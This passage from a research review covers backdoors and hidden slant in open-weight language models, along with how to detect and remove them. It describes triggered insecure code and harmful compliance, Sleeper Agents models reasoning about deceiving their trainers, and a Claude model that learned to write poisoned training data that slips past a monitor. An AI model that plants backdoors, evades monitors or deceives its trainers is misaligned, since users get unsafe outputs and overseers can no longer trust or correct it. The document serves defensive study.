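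CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the party's positions may have taught it negative associations with words such as "Uyghurs", which then affected unrelated work. Training the model to refuse requests may also have interfered. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of the coding requests for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the whole answer in its reasoning. The result resembles a backdoor because a topic sets off the bad behaviour, but there is no evidence that anyone planted it. Neither this study nor CAISI's scores can show what DeepSeek intended.

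### Effects beyond the data's apparent content

CrowdStrike's proposed explanation is a form of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault makes a model behave badly in general. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The effect disappeared when Betley's team kept the same code but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a security class. The model had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people bad code.

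In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang's team at OpenAI tested how much incorrect data it takes to make a model misaligned. They fine-tuned models on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the share that were incorrect. Misaligned answers began to appear at a share somewhere between 25% and 75%. But a pattern in the model's internal activity that the team had linked to misalignment became active at 5%, when the model still passed every behavioural test. The team also found the effect easy to reverse. Training one misaligned model on correct health advice for 35 steps reduced its share of misaligned answers to 0.5%.

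It is unclear how common emergent misalignment is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) detected it in 6 of 23 tests and found it more severe in larger models. In *Position* (2026), 54 of a model's 918 coherent answers (5.9%) met the usual definition of misalignment after fine-tuning on harmless but unusual aesthetic preferences. Earlier work reported about 4% after training on insecure code. Either harmless data can also make a model malicious, or the usual test counts some merely odd answers as malicious. Both possibilities give anyone fine-tuning a model a reason to test it on subjects outside the training data.

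Clarke and colleagues created their German-speaking backdoor with number lists that relied on another such effect, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. In their experiment, a "teacher" model instructed to love cats generated lists of numbers, and the answers of a "student" model fine-tuned on those lists began to express a love of cats too.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect is fragile. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number lists generated by a copy of the model that favoured wolves. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. With a medium-sized LoRA adapter, the figure rose to 50.4%, but much smaller and much larger adapters had little effect, and full fine-tuning had none. The figure fell to 12.9%, close to the original model's rate, when the test left out the standard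 opening instruction used in training. However, Cloud and colleagues had found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, and Nief and colleagues could not check whether the same explanation applies there because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

In the one test reported so far, political slant did not pass from one model to another. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the company CTGT trained a model for financial work on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek V4 Flash claimed that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, but the model trained on its outputs answered that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT used one pair of models and 152 questions about China, each matched with a similar question that did not mention China. By the formula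 above, 152 answers per model give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 16 points and a lower chance for smaller gaps, so the test could have missed a milder slant.

Screening training data for bad examples does not always prevent a trait from passing from one model to another. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested a form of training in which a student model writes answers and a misaligned teacher model guides it towards the answers the teacher would give. A filter removed the worst-looking 15% to 20% of the student's answers before they could affect the training. The resulting Llama model gave misaligned answers 39.6% of the time, compared with 39.3% without the filter, and the results for Qwen and OLMo were similar.

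Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested whether someone could deliberately write harmful training data that passes screening. The Anthropic team told a Claude model to produce data that would make a small research model misaligned, and let Claude practise against a monitor similar to the ones Anthropic uses. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. Someone posting a poisoned dataset online could not normally practise against the company's monitor, but many people who fine-tune open-weight models on public datasets have no monitor.

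### Measuring and retraining in the open

Supporters of open weights reply that publication lets other people find a slant and remove it. The research supports the claim about finding it. Because CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek-R1's weights itself, it could read the model's reasoning and rule out interference from DeepSeek's filters. Waight and colleagues could train Llama 2 on state media, but for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models they had to compare answers in Chinese and English. They found that GPT-4o's Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than its English answer 84% of the time, but they could not run a training experiment to find out why.

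The best-known attempt at removal is R1 1776, which the search company Perplexity released in February 2025. Perplexity's experts listed about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors, and the company collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. It then retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer such prompts factually. Perplexity reported that the new model answered sensitive questions freely and reasoned about as well as before.

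Independent tests mostly supported this, with one exception. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested the version with 70 billion weights by starting its answers for it and seeing which topics it avoided. Their attempts to bring out the old censorship failed at full precision, but a quantized copy still gave some refusals that matched the party's line. Many people run models of that size only in quantized form, so the slant could return in the copies they use. Similarly, Ozerov found that some fine-tuned versions of newer Qwen models endorsed Chinese government positions less often than the original but still sometimes showed its bias.

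Retraining also fixes only what the retrainer thinks to look for. Perplexity began with a list of topics Beijing was already known to censor. Nobody has a comparable list for a model that favours a supplier's products or plays down one company's safety record, so a user would have to suspect the slant before collecting the examples needed to remove it.

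## Checking a downloaded model for tampering and hidden behaviour

Hashes and signatures can confirm with near certainty that a downloaded model is the file its maker published, but not that it behaves as the maker claims. Researchers have several partial tests for backdoors, but none can show that a model is free of them.

### Hashes, signatures and lineage records

SHA-256, the usual formula for computing a file's hash, produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. If a download's hash matches the published one, the download is therefore the developer's exact file.

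A hash check works only if the published hash is genuine, as Tanveer points out. An intruder who replaces a model on a hub may also be able to replace the hash on the same page, so a hash from the developer's own website is better evidence.

A digital signature deals with this problem by tying the hash to an identity. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, maintains a tool for signing whole model folders, which works in four steps:

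1. The developer's software hashes every file in the folder, including the tokenizer and chat template, and lists the names and hashes in a manifest.
2. It signs the manifest with a private key that only the developer holds. Alternatively, the developer logs in to an existing account, and a service called Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate for that identity and records the signature in a public log.
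3. The developer publishes the signature with the model.
4. The user's software checks that the signature belongs to the expected developer, hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest.

The check detects a replaced chat template even if the weights are unchanged, whereas a hash of the weight file alone would still match.

The user has to know whose signature to expect. Mir2k, the account that hid a Windows trojan in two models, could have signed both, and the signatures would have correctly shown that the files came from Mir2k. A signature is still valid if an insider poisoned the model before the company signed it.

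Lineage records extend signing to modified versions of a model. Each party that changes a model signs a statement with the hash of the model it started from, a description of the change and the hash of the result. Someone who downloads a quantized fine-tune can then check that the quantizer's starting hash matches the fine-tuner's result, and that the fine-tuner's starting hash matches the original developer's release. The chain breaks if anyone leaves out a statement. Today the ancestry shown on a Hugging Face page is usually just what the uploader entered.

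Casper and colleagues note that long supply chains give more people the chance to add a backdoor and make it harder to determine who is accountable. Signed lineage would help with accountability by identifying who made each change. But it would not reveal the backdoor, because a fine-tuner can truthfully record the dataset's name and hash without knowing that some of its examples are poisoned.

### Why published data and code do not settle the matter

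Users of open-source software can do more than check a signature. Two people who compile the same source code under controlled conditions get programs that match bit for bit, so anyone can confirm that a program came from the published code. They can then read the code to see what it does. Zingg and colleagues argue that neither step works for language models, even when the developer publishes the weights, data and training code.

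An organisation that retrained the model to check where its weights came from would not get identical weights, even if it could afford to retrain it. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because rounding loses the 1, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. Chips that do thousands of additions at once don't always combine them in the same order, and the tiny differences build up from one training step to the next.

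Tanveer's measurements suggest that a small malicious change to a model could easily go unnoticed among harmless differences. Two copies of GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings, but with different random seeds, had an average divergence of 0.0566. That is about 3,800 times the divergence between the clean Phi-2 and Tanveer's backdoored version. GPT-2 and Phi-2 are different models, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

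Inspecting the model's weights is no easier. A programmer can find the line of source code that sends a file to a stranger, but in a model the equivalent instruction may be spread over many weights that also do other work, and nobody can reliably predict behaviour from them. The training data is readable, but there is too much of it to inspect closely, and a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. Zingg and colleagues cite attacks in which the poisoned text never appears word for word in the data, or in which the attacker encrypts the hidden capability until a trigger appears. Even someone who found the poisoned data might be unable to prove that the developer included it deliberately, since the developer could have collected it by accident.

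Researchers have proposed several ways to prove how a model was trained without relying on the developer's word. In proof-of-learning, the developer saves intermediate versions of the model, and a verifier repeats selected stretches of training to see whether each version leads to roughly the next. Zingg and colleagues consider this method too fragile to rely on. Zero-knowledge proofs would let a developer prove mathematically that it followed the stated procedure, but they are too demanding for developers to use in practice. Verifiable training makes training repeatable so that a verifier can check the result. It has worked for models with about 1 billion weights, but it requires a lot of computing from the verifier and is not yet efficient enough for the largest models.

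In attested training, the developer runs the training code in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a chip that even the machine's owner cannot tamper with. The chip computes a hash of the code it loads and signs that hash with a key the manufacturer has certified. The training code adds hashes of the data it read and the weights it produced. A user can then check the manufacturer's signature and compare all the hashes with the published files. So far this has worked only for small models and for fine-tuning, though newer graphics chips with trusted environments may make larger training runs possible. Users would also have to trust the manufacturer and hope that nobody breaks into the sealed environment.

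If these methods worked at full scale, they would show that a particular dataset produced a particular model. The dataset could still contain poison.

### Testing a model from the outside

The simplest way to look for a backdoor is to send the model prompts and read its replies. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) treats this as the realistic approach for someone who downloads a model from a hub, who typically has neither the training data nor the original weights to compare it with.

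Trying every possible trigger is impractical unless the trigger is very short. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000³, or 10<sup>15</sup>, possible three-token triggers. At 1,000 prompts a second, testing each one once would take about 32,000 years. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a composite backdoor that needs one phrase in the application's instructions and another in the user's message. With three tokens in each phrase, the number of combinations rises to 10<sup>30</sup>. If the trigger is a topic or a style of writing, a tester cannot list all the possibilities.

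A tester who knows what bad behaviour to look for has a better chance of finding a backdoor. To measure how much this knowledge helps, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They assume the tester has the weights and knows the behaviour of concern, such as complying with harmful requests, but does not know the trigger and has no training data or clean copy of the model.

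One of their methods was a simple look-up. They took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger, inserted each one into about 150 prompts and counted how often the bad behaviour appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. This test was easier than a real search because the team had put the real trigger on the list. At 1,000 prompts a second, a real tester could try all 100,000 single tokens on 150 prompts each in about four hours, but trying every pair of tokens would take nearly 50 years.

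Harmless tokens can also look like triggers. In one backdoored Llama-3.1-8B, a typical random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. A safety classifier built on Qwen3-4B changed its answer for 97% of random tokens, so although the real trigger ranked first in that test, the ranking was meaningless. In another Qwen3-4B model, 344 candidates ranked above the real trigger. Hughes and colleagues suggest that such fragility is a warning sign. It is a reason not to rely on the model's refusals, but careless training can also make a model fragile.

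The backdoored models' average scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of those of matching clean models, but scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, unexpectedly differed by as much as 10%. They fell when the backdoor suppressed refusals and rose when it made the model negative about something. Such a difference could hint at a backdoor, but noticing it required a clean model fine-tuned on the same ordinary data, which someone downloading a stranger's model would not have.

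### Reconstructing the trigger from the model

A tester with the weights can try to work out the trigger instead of guessing it. One approach is to start with a random string and use the weights to calculate which changes would make the bad behaviour more likely. Hughes and colleagues tried three versions of this search, and none found the planted trigger. The searches instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that push almost any model into misbehaving.

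A scanner that Microsoft researchers published in February 2026 avoids this by extracting poisoned training data from the model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored models often memorise their poisoned examples more strongly than their clean ones. The scanner needs only the model's files and does no training, and users don't have to know the trigger or the bad behaviour in advance.

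The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. With no message to answer, the model tends to produce text resembling its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. It then searches the outputs for recurring strings, using a technique from biology for finding repeated patterns in DNA, and cuts those strings into short candidates.

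Next, the scanner places each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates

$$L(x) = \gamma A(x) + \delta H(x) + \zeta D(x),$$

where a low total is suspicious and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set how much each part counts. $A$ measures attention, the mechanism that decides how much each token influences the processing of later ones. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the trigger mostly influence one another, and the rest of the prompt pays them little attention, so $A$ is low. $H$ is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the reply. Eight equally likely next tokens give an entropy of 3 bits, while a certain one gives zero, so $H$ falls when a trigger forces one fixed answer. $D$ is the average log-probability of the reply the model gave without the candidate. It falls when the candidate makes that normal reply unlikely.

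The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and tests whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers. It doesn't need the exact trigger, because backdoors often respond to part of it. In one very small model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the Microsoft scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It caught 36 of the 41 that had learned to give one fixed reply, and 5 of the 6 that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It caught 83% of the backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 77% for BAIT, a scanner that reconstructs the attacker's intended output, and 42% for ICLScan, which has to be given the bad behaviour in advance. When the Microsoft scanner missed a backdoor, the trigger usually had not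 stood out among the recurring strings or had not ranked in the top ten.

These are good results for a tool that starts with so little information, but the test conditions favoured it. The team made 45 of the 47 models itself, and each had a fixed trigger. The paper warns that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that only partly match its trigger, or to respond to a changing context. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models, and recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

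The scanner also depends on the model having memorised poisoned examples, and an attacker who edits the weights directly may not use any. Tanveer tried a smaller version of the method on two altered Llama-3.2-3B models, generating 39 outputs from each. The model trained on poisoned data produced the attacker's target phrase in 31 outputs, though never the trigger. The model with edited weights produced neither the phrase nor the trigger.

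Reconstructing a trigger is even harder when it is an idea instead of a string. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify such triggers from the model's internals when they already knew the bad action. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to identify and output its own trigger. This training changes the model being tested, and the user still has to verify any trigger it outputs.

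### Probing activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes inside its layers as it processes an input. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results. Researchers choose these multipliers so that the total is high in one situation and low in another. A user could run such a probe while the model is working and stop the model when the total rises too high, without knowing what triggers the backdoor.

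*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes detected when backdoored models were about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Some of the probes worked even though researchers had built them from generic pairs of contrasting statements that did not contain the trigger. Detecting the moment of misbehaviour may therefore be easier than finding its cause. But a company cannot use a high AUROC alone to decide where to set the alarm on an unfamiliar model, and the backdoors in these tests were ones that researchers had planted for study.

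More detailed probes can show how a backdoor works once an auditor knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a fixed phrase. The team used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of them active at once. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. But these features did not necessarily control the behaviour, so an auditor could not assume that switching one off would stop the backdoor.

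Hughes and colleagues used another internal measurement to sort real triggers from jailbreaks. They calculated how much each candidate string reduced the sensitivity of the model's refusal mechanism to its weights and input. Planted triggers reduced it strongly, as though the model were bypassing the mechanism, while most other strings that produced bad behaviour did not. Filtering this way removed most of the false positives and kept nearly all the real triggers. The tester would still need a candidate list that contained the trigger.

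### Comparing with a trusted original

If a user has a clean copy of the original model, a program can subtract its weights from those of the downloaded model and look for unusually large changes. This exposes a crude edit to a model that was supposed to be unaltered. Fine-tunes are harder to judge. In the two Llama fine-tunes that Tanveer compared, the largest change stood out from the rest by 14.64 standard deviations in the poisoned one and 14.08 in the clean one, and Tanveer's rule flagged both.

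Comparing how two models process text gives more information. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a suspect model and a public model they assume is clean, which can come from a different family. They fine-tune the clean model until its activations match the suspect's on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model copies the suspect's normal behaviour but has no chance to learn the hidden one, because ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger. The team then measures the remaining gap on a new prompt $x$ with

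$$s(x) = \sum_{l} \lVert h_l^{\text{ref}}(x) - h_l^{\text{sus}}(x) \rVert,$$

where $h_l$ is the list of activations at layer $l$ in the reference or the suspect model. A large gap means that the suspect is doing something on this prompt that the reference never learned from ordinary text.

The method does not require the exact trigger, because prompts on related subjects also produce larger gaps. The team ranked 518 groups of test prompts for each model and scored each ranking by how near the top the relevant groups came, with 1 being perfect. With a variant of the formula that compares only the directions of the activations, eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, while random rankings averaged between 0.17 and 0.31. The lowest score was for a backdoor triggered by a fixed string, perhaps because a meaningless string has few related subjects.

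Some of the largest gaps in the paper provide little evidence of how well the method would work in real use, because they come from prompts that contained the trigger itself. In a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, such prompts stood out by 204 standard deviations, while prompts that only came close to the trigger stood out by less than 4. The team also added a few groups of prompts near the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain something similar. The method ranks groups of prompts by how suspicious they are, so even a clean model has ten most suspicious groups, and someone has to read them and decide whether they indicate a real problem.

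An attacker who expects this comparison can train the backdoored model to stay close to the original on ordinary prompts. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried this against their own method, they could not hide the backdoor without weakening it. Hughes and colleagues trained similar "ghost" backdoors. Those meant to suppress refusals mostly failed, producing misbehaviour on about 9% of triggered prompts, compared with 39% for ordinary backdoors. Those meant to make the model's tone negative still worked about 68% of the time, excluding the Llama-3.1-8B models, which the training ruined. Hughes and colleagues did not test whether a comparison like Haselhorst's would catch these backdoors.

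### Combining the tests in one scanner

No single test covers every kind of backdoor, so Tanveer's scanner combines several. It compares the model's weights with those of a clean original, if the user has one. It then tries rare and special tokens as possible triggers, looks for unusual activations, and inserts the most promising candidates into realistic conversations. It checks the model's replies for requests to run programs, open files or download something, but never carries out those requests. It then labels the model backdoored, suspicious or clean. Only a request for a risky action in one of these conversations is enough for the label "backdoored".

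Tanveer reports the results for 22 models, which took between about 7 and 146 seconds each:

| | Labelled backdoored | Labelled suspicious | Labelled clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 backdoored models | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean models | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The scanner supported its "backdoored" label with evidence that a reviewer could check by repeating the prompt. For one model, it found a token that made the model request Notepad, and for another, it found six candidates that made the model request the calculator. Both programs were harmless stand-ins for those an attacker might run.

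The "suspicious" label is almost useless. The scanner gave it to 18 models, 17 of them clean, because rare tokens cause odd activations in ordinary models too. A company that rejected every suspicious model would have rejected all 22. Earlier versions of the scanner had also raised false alarms, including one over a harmless tutorial on text encoding, and Tanveer refined the labelling rules on these same models, so the results probably overstate the scanner's accuracy. Tanveer presents it as a tool for deciding what to investigate, and the figures don't support using it for more than that.

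False alarms matter even more for a hub that wants to scan every model. The Malspark scan for malicious files covered about 3.27 million models. A backdoor scanner that wrongly flagged 2% of that many clean models would raise about 65,000 false alarms. If the hub also held 100 backdoored models and the scanner caught 88 of them, only about one flagged model in 745 would have a backdoor. Reviewers who kept finding nothing would probably stop taking the warnings seriously.

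Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that doesn't rule out a 2% false-alarm rate. A scanner with that rate would clear 13 clean models in a row 77% of the time, and one with a 20% rate would do so about 5% of the time. Researchers would have to test hundreds or thousands of clean models, including many legitimate fine-tunes, to know how often a scanner would raise false alarms on a real model hub.

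Reviewing false alarms is more manageable if the hub scans the most-downloaded models first. About 1.5% of Hugging Face's repositories, or roughly 49,000 models, account for nearly all of its downloads. At a 2% false-alarm rate, scanning them would produce about 980 wrong flags. Reviewers could plausibly check that many, especially if each flag came with a candidate trigger to test.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

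Better scanners may reduce the number of missed backdoors, but mathematics sets a limit on what any scanner can promise. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can build certain models with backdoors that no efficient test can detect. "Undetectable" has an exact meaning here. For every test $T$ that runs in a reasonable time,

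$$\big|\Pr[T(\text{honest model}) = 1] - \Pr[T(\text{backdoored model}) = 1]\big| \le \varepsilon(n),$$

where an output of 1 means that the test raises an alarm. The number $n$ is a security setting, like the length of an encryption key, and $\varepsilon(n)$ shrinks extremely quickly as $n$ grows. The test therefore raises an alarm about equally often whether or not the model has a backdoor.

The paper has two main results, which rest on different assumptions. One concerns testers who can only send inputs and see outputs. The trainer modifies a classifier so that it checks each input for a hidden, valid digital signature. Only the trainer has the key for making these signatures, so nobody else can find an input that sets off the backdoor, provided the signature scheme is secure. This works for any classifier, but a tester who can look inside the model might notice the added check.

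The other result holds even if the tester has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simpler learning method called random Fourier features, which passes the data through a layer of randomly chosen weights and trains only what comes after. The dishonest trainer draws the "random" weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. Someone who knows the pattern can change the model's answer by slightly adjusting almost any input. Detecting the pattern would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve this problem, which cryptographers believe is true.

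If its assumptions hold, the theorem rules out an efficient test that catches every backdoor in every kind of model. But random Fourier features are very different from the large language models on Hugging Face, so the theorem does not show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in Llama or Qwen, or by poisoning some web pages. It also does not show that existing backdoors are undetectable, and Microsoft's scanner found most of the ones it was tested on.

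*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives defenders some help against poisoned data. The result applies to attackers who teach a model its trigger rule only through labelled examples. If training can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoned labels to install a rule that works but is impossible to reconstruct.

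Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 billion to 9 billion weights, using trigger rules based on a secret key. The attack and the reconstruction both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn, but neither did better than chance when learning the rule was as hard as solving a cryptographic problem.

The defender in this proof already has examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which someone checking a new download does not. The result is more useful after an attack, when investigators have logs of what happened. The proof also covers only poisoned labels, so it does not apply to Goldwasser's backdoors, which enter through the randomness of training, or to those that Draguns and colleagues (2024) wrote directly into a model's weights.

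### Whether many eyes make models safer

Even for software, the evidence is mixed on the argument, often made by supporters of open source, that someone will find every bug if enough people read the code. Zingg and colleagues cite a study that found no significant difference between open and closed programs in the number or severity of flaws. They also cite cases in which serious flaws remained in public code for years.

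Open code makes it easier to investigate a suspicion. In 2024, an attacker added a backdoor to xz Utils, a widely used compression tool, after spending about two years gaining its maintainers' trust. An engineer noticed that remote logins had become slightly slow and traced the cause to the tool's files. Someone who notices an odd answer from a language model can reproduce it, but cannot trace it to a line of code that explains it.

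Auditors with access to a model's weights can still check far more than users of a hosted model can. Microsoft's scanner, activation probes and comparisons with an original all need the model's files, and an auditor who has those files can run these tests without the developer's permission.

Microsoft's scanner caught 41 of 47 simple backdoors using only the published files, so Zingg and colleagues seem too pessimistic about such backdoors when they conclude that publishing the weights and data "does not meaningfully help in detecting poisoned models". Their conclusion is fair for backdoors designed to evade known scanners. Almost all the evidence comes from backdoors that researchers planted, so nobody knows how well the tools would work against a capable attacker trying to stay hidden.

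Having many people able to inspect a model also helps only if some of them do so and share what they find. One careful audit of a popular model could serve everyone who has the same file, because they can compare its hash with that of the file the auditor tested. An auditor who finds a backdoor can publish the hash as a warning. A fine-tuned or quantized copy has a different hash, though, and needs its own test because either change can switch on a hidden backdoor.

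## Whether a flaw can be removed from trained weights

A programmer can often close a security hole in ordinary software by changing a few lines of code. A language model's behaviour is spread over many weights, so repairing a flaw usually means training the model on examples of correct behaviour. That training may correct only its responses to prompts that resemble the examples, and it can damage the model's other abilities.

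Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) measured both problems in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*. They planted six backdoors in each of two models with 4 billion weights, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, and then tried an obvious repair, which was to fine-tune the model on general requests that contained the trigger, each paired with a normal answer. The repair cut the success rate of backdoors that made the model insult the user or refuse a request from about 99% to 1% or less. But the backdoors that made the model insert a secret key into its code still worked 84% to 91.5% of the time, probably because the repair data did not focus on coding. In models with the refusal backdoor, the repair also raised the rate of compliance with harmful requests by 12 to 19 percentage points, perhaps because training them not to refuse after the trigger made them less likely to refuse in general.

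### What each method needs

Repair methods differ mainly in how much the repairer has to know about the flaw.

| Method | What the repairer has to know | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | Which training data caused the flaw | The full cost of training a model | The flaw returns if its cause is still in the data |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | Nothing about the trigger | Low | Many backdoors survive |
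| Unlearning, or training the model away from a bad response | The bad response, and often the trigger | Low | Results vary widely between backdoors |
| Pruning | Nothing about the trigger | Low | The backdoor may use weights that pruning keeps |
| Editing weights | The trigger, or the exact fact to correct | Low | The edit can weaken refusals or be too narrow |
| Adding an adapter | Which behaviour to strengthen | Very low once someone has made the adapter | The model may refuse more harmless requests |

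*Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods on 20 backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Before repair, the backdoors made the model comply with 91% to 99% of harmful requests. The model still complied with 78% to 99% after ordinary fine-tuning, 91% to 99% after pruning, and 91% to 97% after the use of a weight editor designed to correct single facts. An unlearning method did better on some backdoors, but compliance still ranged from 19% to 97%.

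The team was promoting its own method, so it had little reason to make the others perform well. But Kim and colleagues got similar results for fine-tuning on clean data. On average, the backdoors still worked 69% of the time in Gemma and 65% in Qwen, though some were nearly gone and others barely weakened. A more elaborate method called CROW, which doesn't require the trigger, cut the average to 5% in Gemma but only to 63% in Qwen. In Gemma it also lowered benchmark scores by about 15% and raised compliance with harmful requests by 20 points.

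Zingg and colleagues conclude that only retraining from scratch can ensure a flaw is gone, and they warn that lighter methods sometimes teach a model to hide the flaw better. But even when retraining, the developer has to find the cause. If the poisoned documents are still in the training data, the new model will probably learn the same backdoor.

### Sleeper Agents and what came after

*Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024, is still the best-known evidence that safety training can leave a backdoor in place. They built two main kinds of backdoored model. One wrote secure code when the prompt contained a certain year, but inserted exploitable flaws when the prompt contained the following year. The other behaved normally until a marker appeared in the prompt, then repeated a hostile sentence.

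The team then tried three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless ones, and adversarial training. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour, and developers train the model to respond to them differently. The backdoors survived, especially in the largest models and in those the team had trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. After adversarial training, the models stopped producing the hostile sentence without the trigger but still produced it when the trigger was present. A developer who didn't know the trigger could therefore have thought the training had worked.

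Later experiments show that some backdoors are much easier to remove. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), clean fine-tuning completely removed a simple backdoor from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights and left it working less than 5% of the time in a Llama model with 1 billion. A backdoor that the researchers designed to persist survived almost intact. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning also substantially weakened backdoors in agents, but that attackers can make these backdoors more durable.

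The choice of trigger also matters. Zhang's pretraining backdoor succeeded on 92% of tasks when the trigger was an ordinary string, but on only 10.5% when it was a rare string. Both figures count a task as a success if any of 32 attempts ran the malicious command, so the rate for a single attempt would be lower.

Hubinger and colleagues' result therefore does not apply to every backdoor. But a user who doesn't know the trigger cannot tell whether fine-tuning has removed a backdoor.

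### Editing out a backdoor with a known trigger

Once someone has identified the trigger, Kim and colleagues' own method, NEEDLE, can remove the backdoor without further training. It compares the model's average activations with and without the trigger. The difference gives a direction $b$, a pattern of activity associated with the backdoor. A similar comparison between refusals and compliant answers gives four directions associated with refusing harmful requests, which form the columns of a matrix $R$. NEEDLE then changes a weight matrix $W$ to

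$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}, \qquad u = b - RR^{\top}b.$$

The vector $u$ is the part of the backdoor direction that does not overlap with refusal. After the edit, the matrix adds nothing along $b$, and its output along the refusal directions stays the same. The method repeats this edit layer by layer, correcting for the small changes that earlier edits cause in later layers.

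On average, the six backdoors then worked 1.7% of the time in Gemma and 5% in Qwen, and benchmark scores fell by less than 1%. In one Gemma model, removing the backdoor direction without protecting the refusal directions raised compliance with harmful requests by 14 points, compared with 5.8 points for the full method. Backdoors that made the model refuse ordinary requests were the hardest to remove, because their direction overlaps with the refusals that NEEDLE is meant to preserve. One of these still worked 15.5% of the time in Qwen.

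### Removing unknown backdoors along with a known one

Training a model to ignore one trigger can also disable backdoors that the person repairing it doesn't know about. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested this on six models with 1 billion to 8 billion weights. Most of the models had eight backdoors, with effects such as switching to French or German, writing in capitals, or repeating a fixed sentence. The team trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time and checked how this affected the other backdoors.

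In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor also stopped the model from switching to French. The same amount of training on text without triggers had no such effect, so further training alone does not explain the loss. The two fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of the others. Every trigger in the study was a sequence of three unusual words, so the models may have learned to ignore such strings. A backdoor triggered by a topic might well survive.

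A defender who knows of no backdoor in a model could plant one and then remove it, hoping to remove any attacker's backdoor too. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes 115 experiments with this method. Planting the defender's backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and removing it then eliminated almost all the rest. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) also reports large reductions, including for a backdoor whose trigger had several separate parts. These results are promising, but Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could use the same research to design backdoors that resist the method.

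### Patcher: repairing a model after one reported failure

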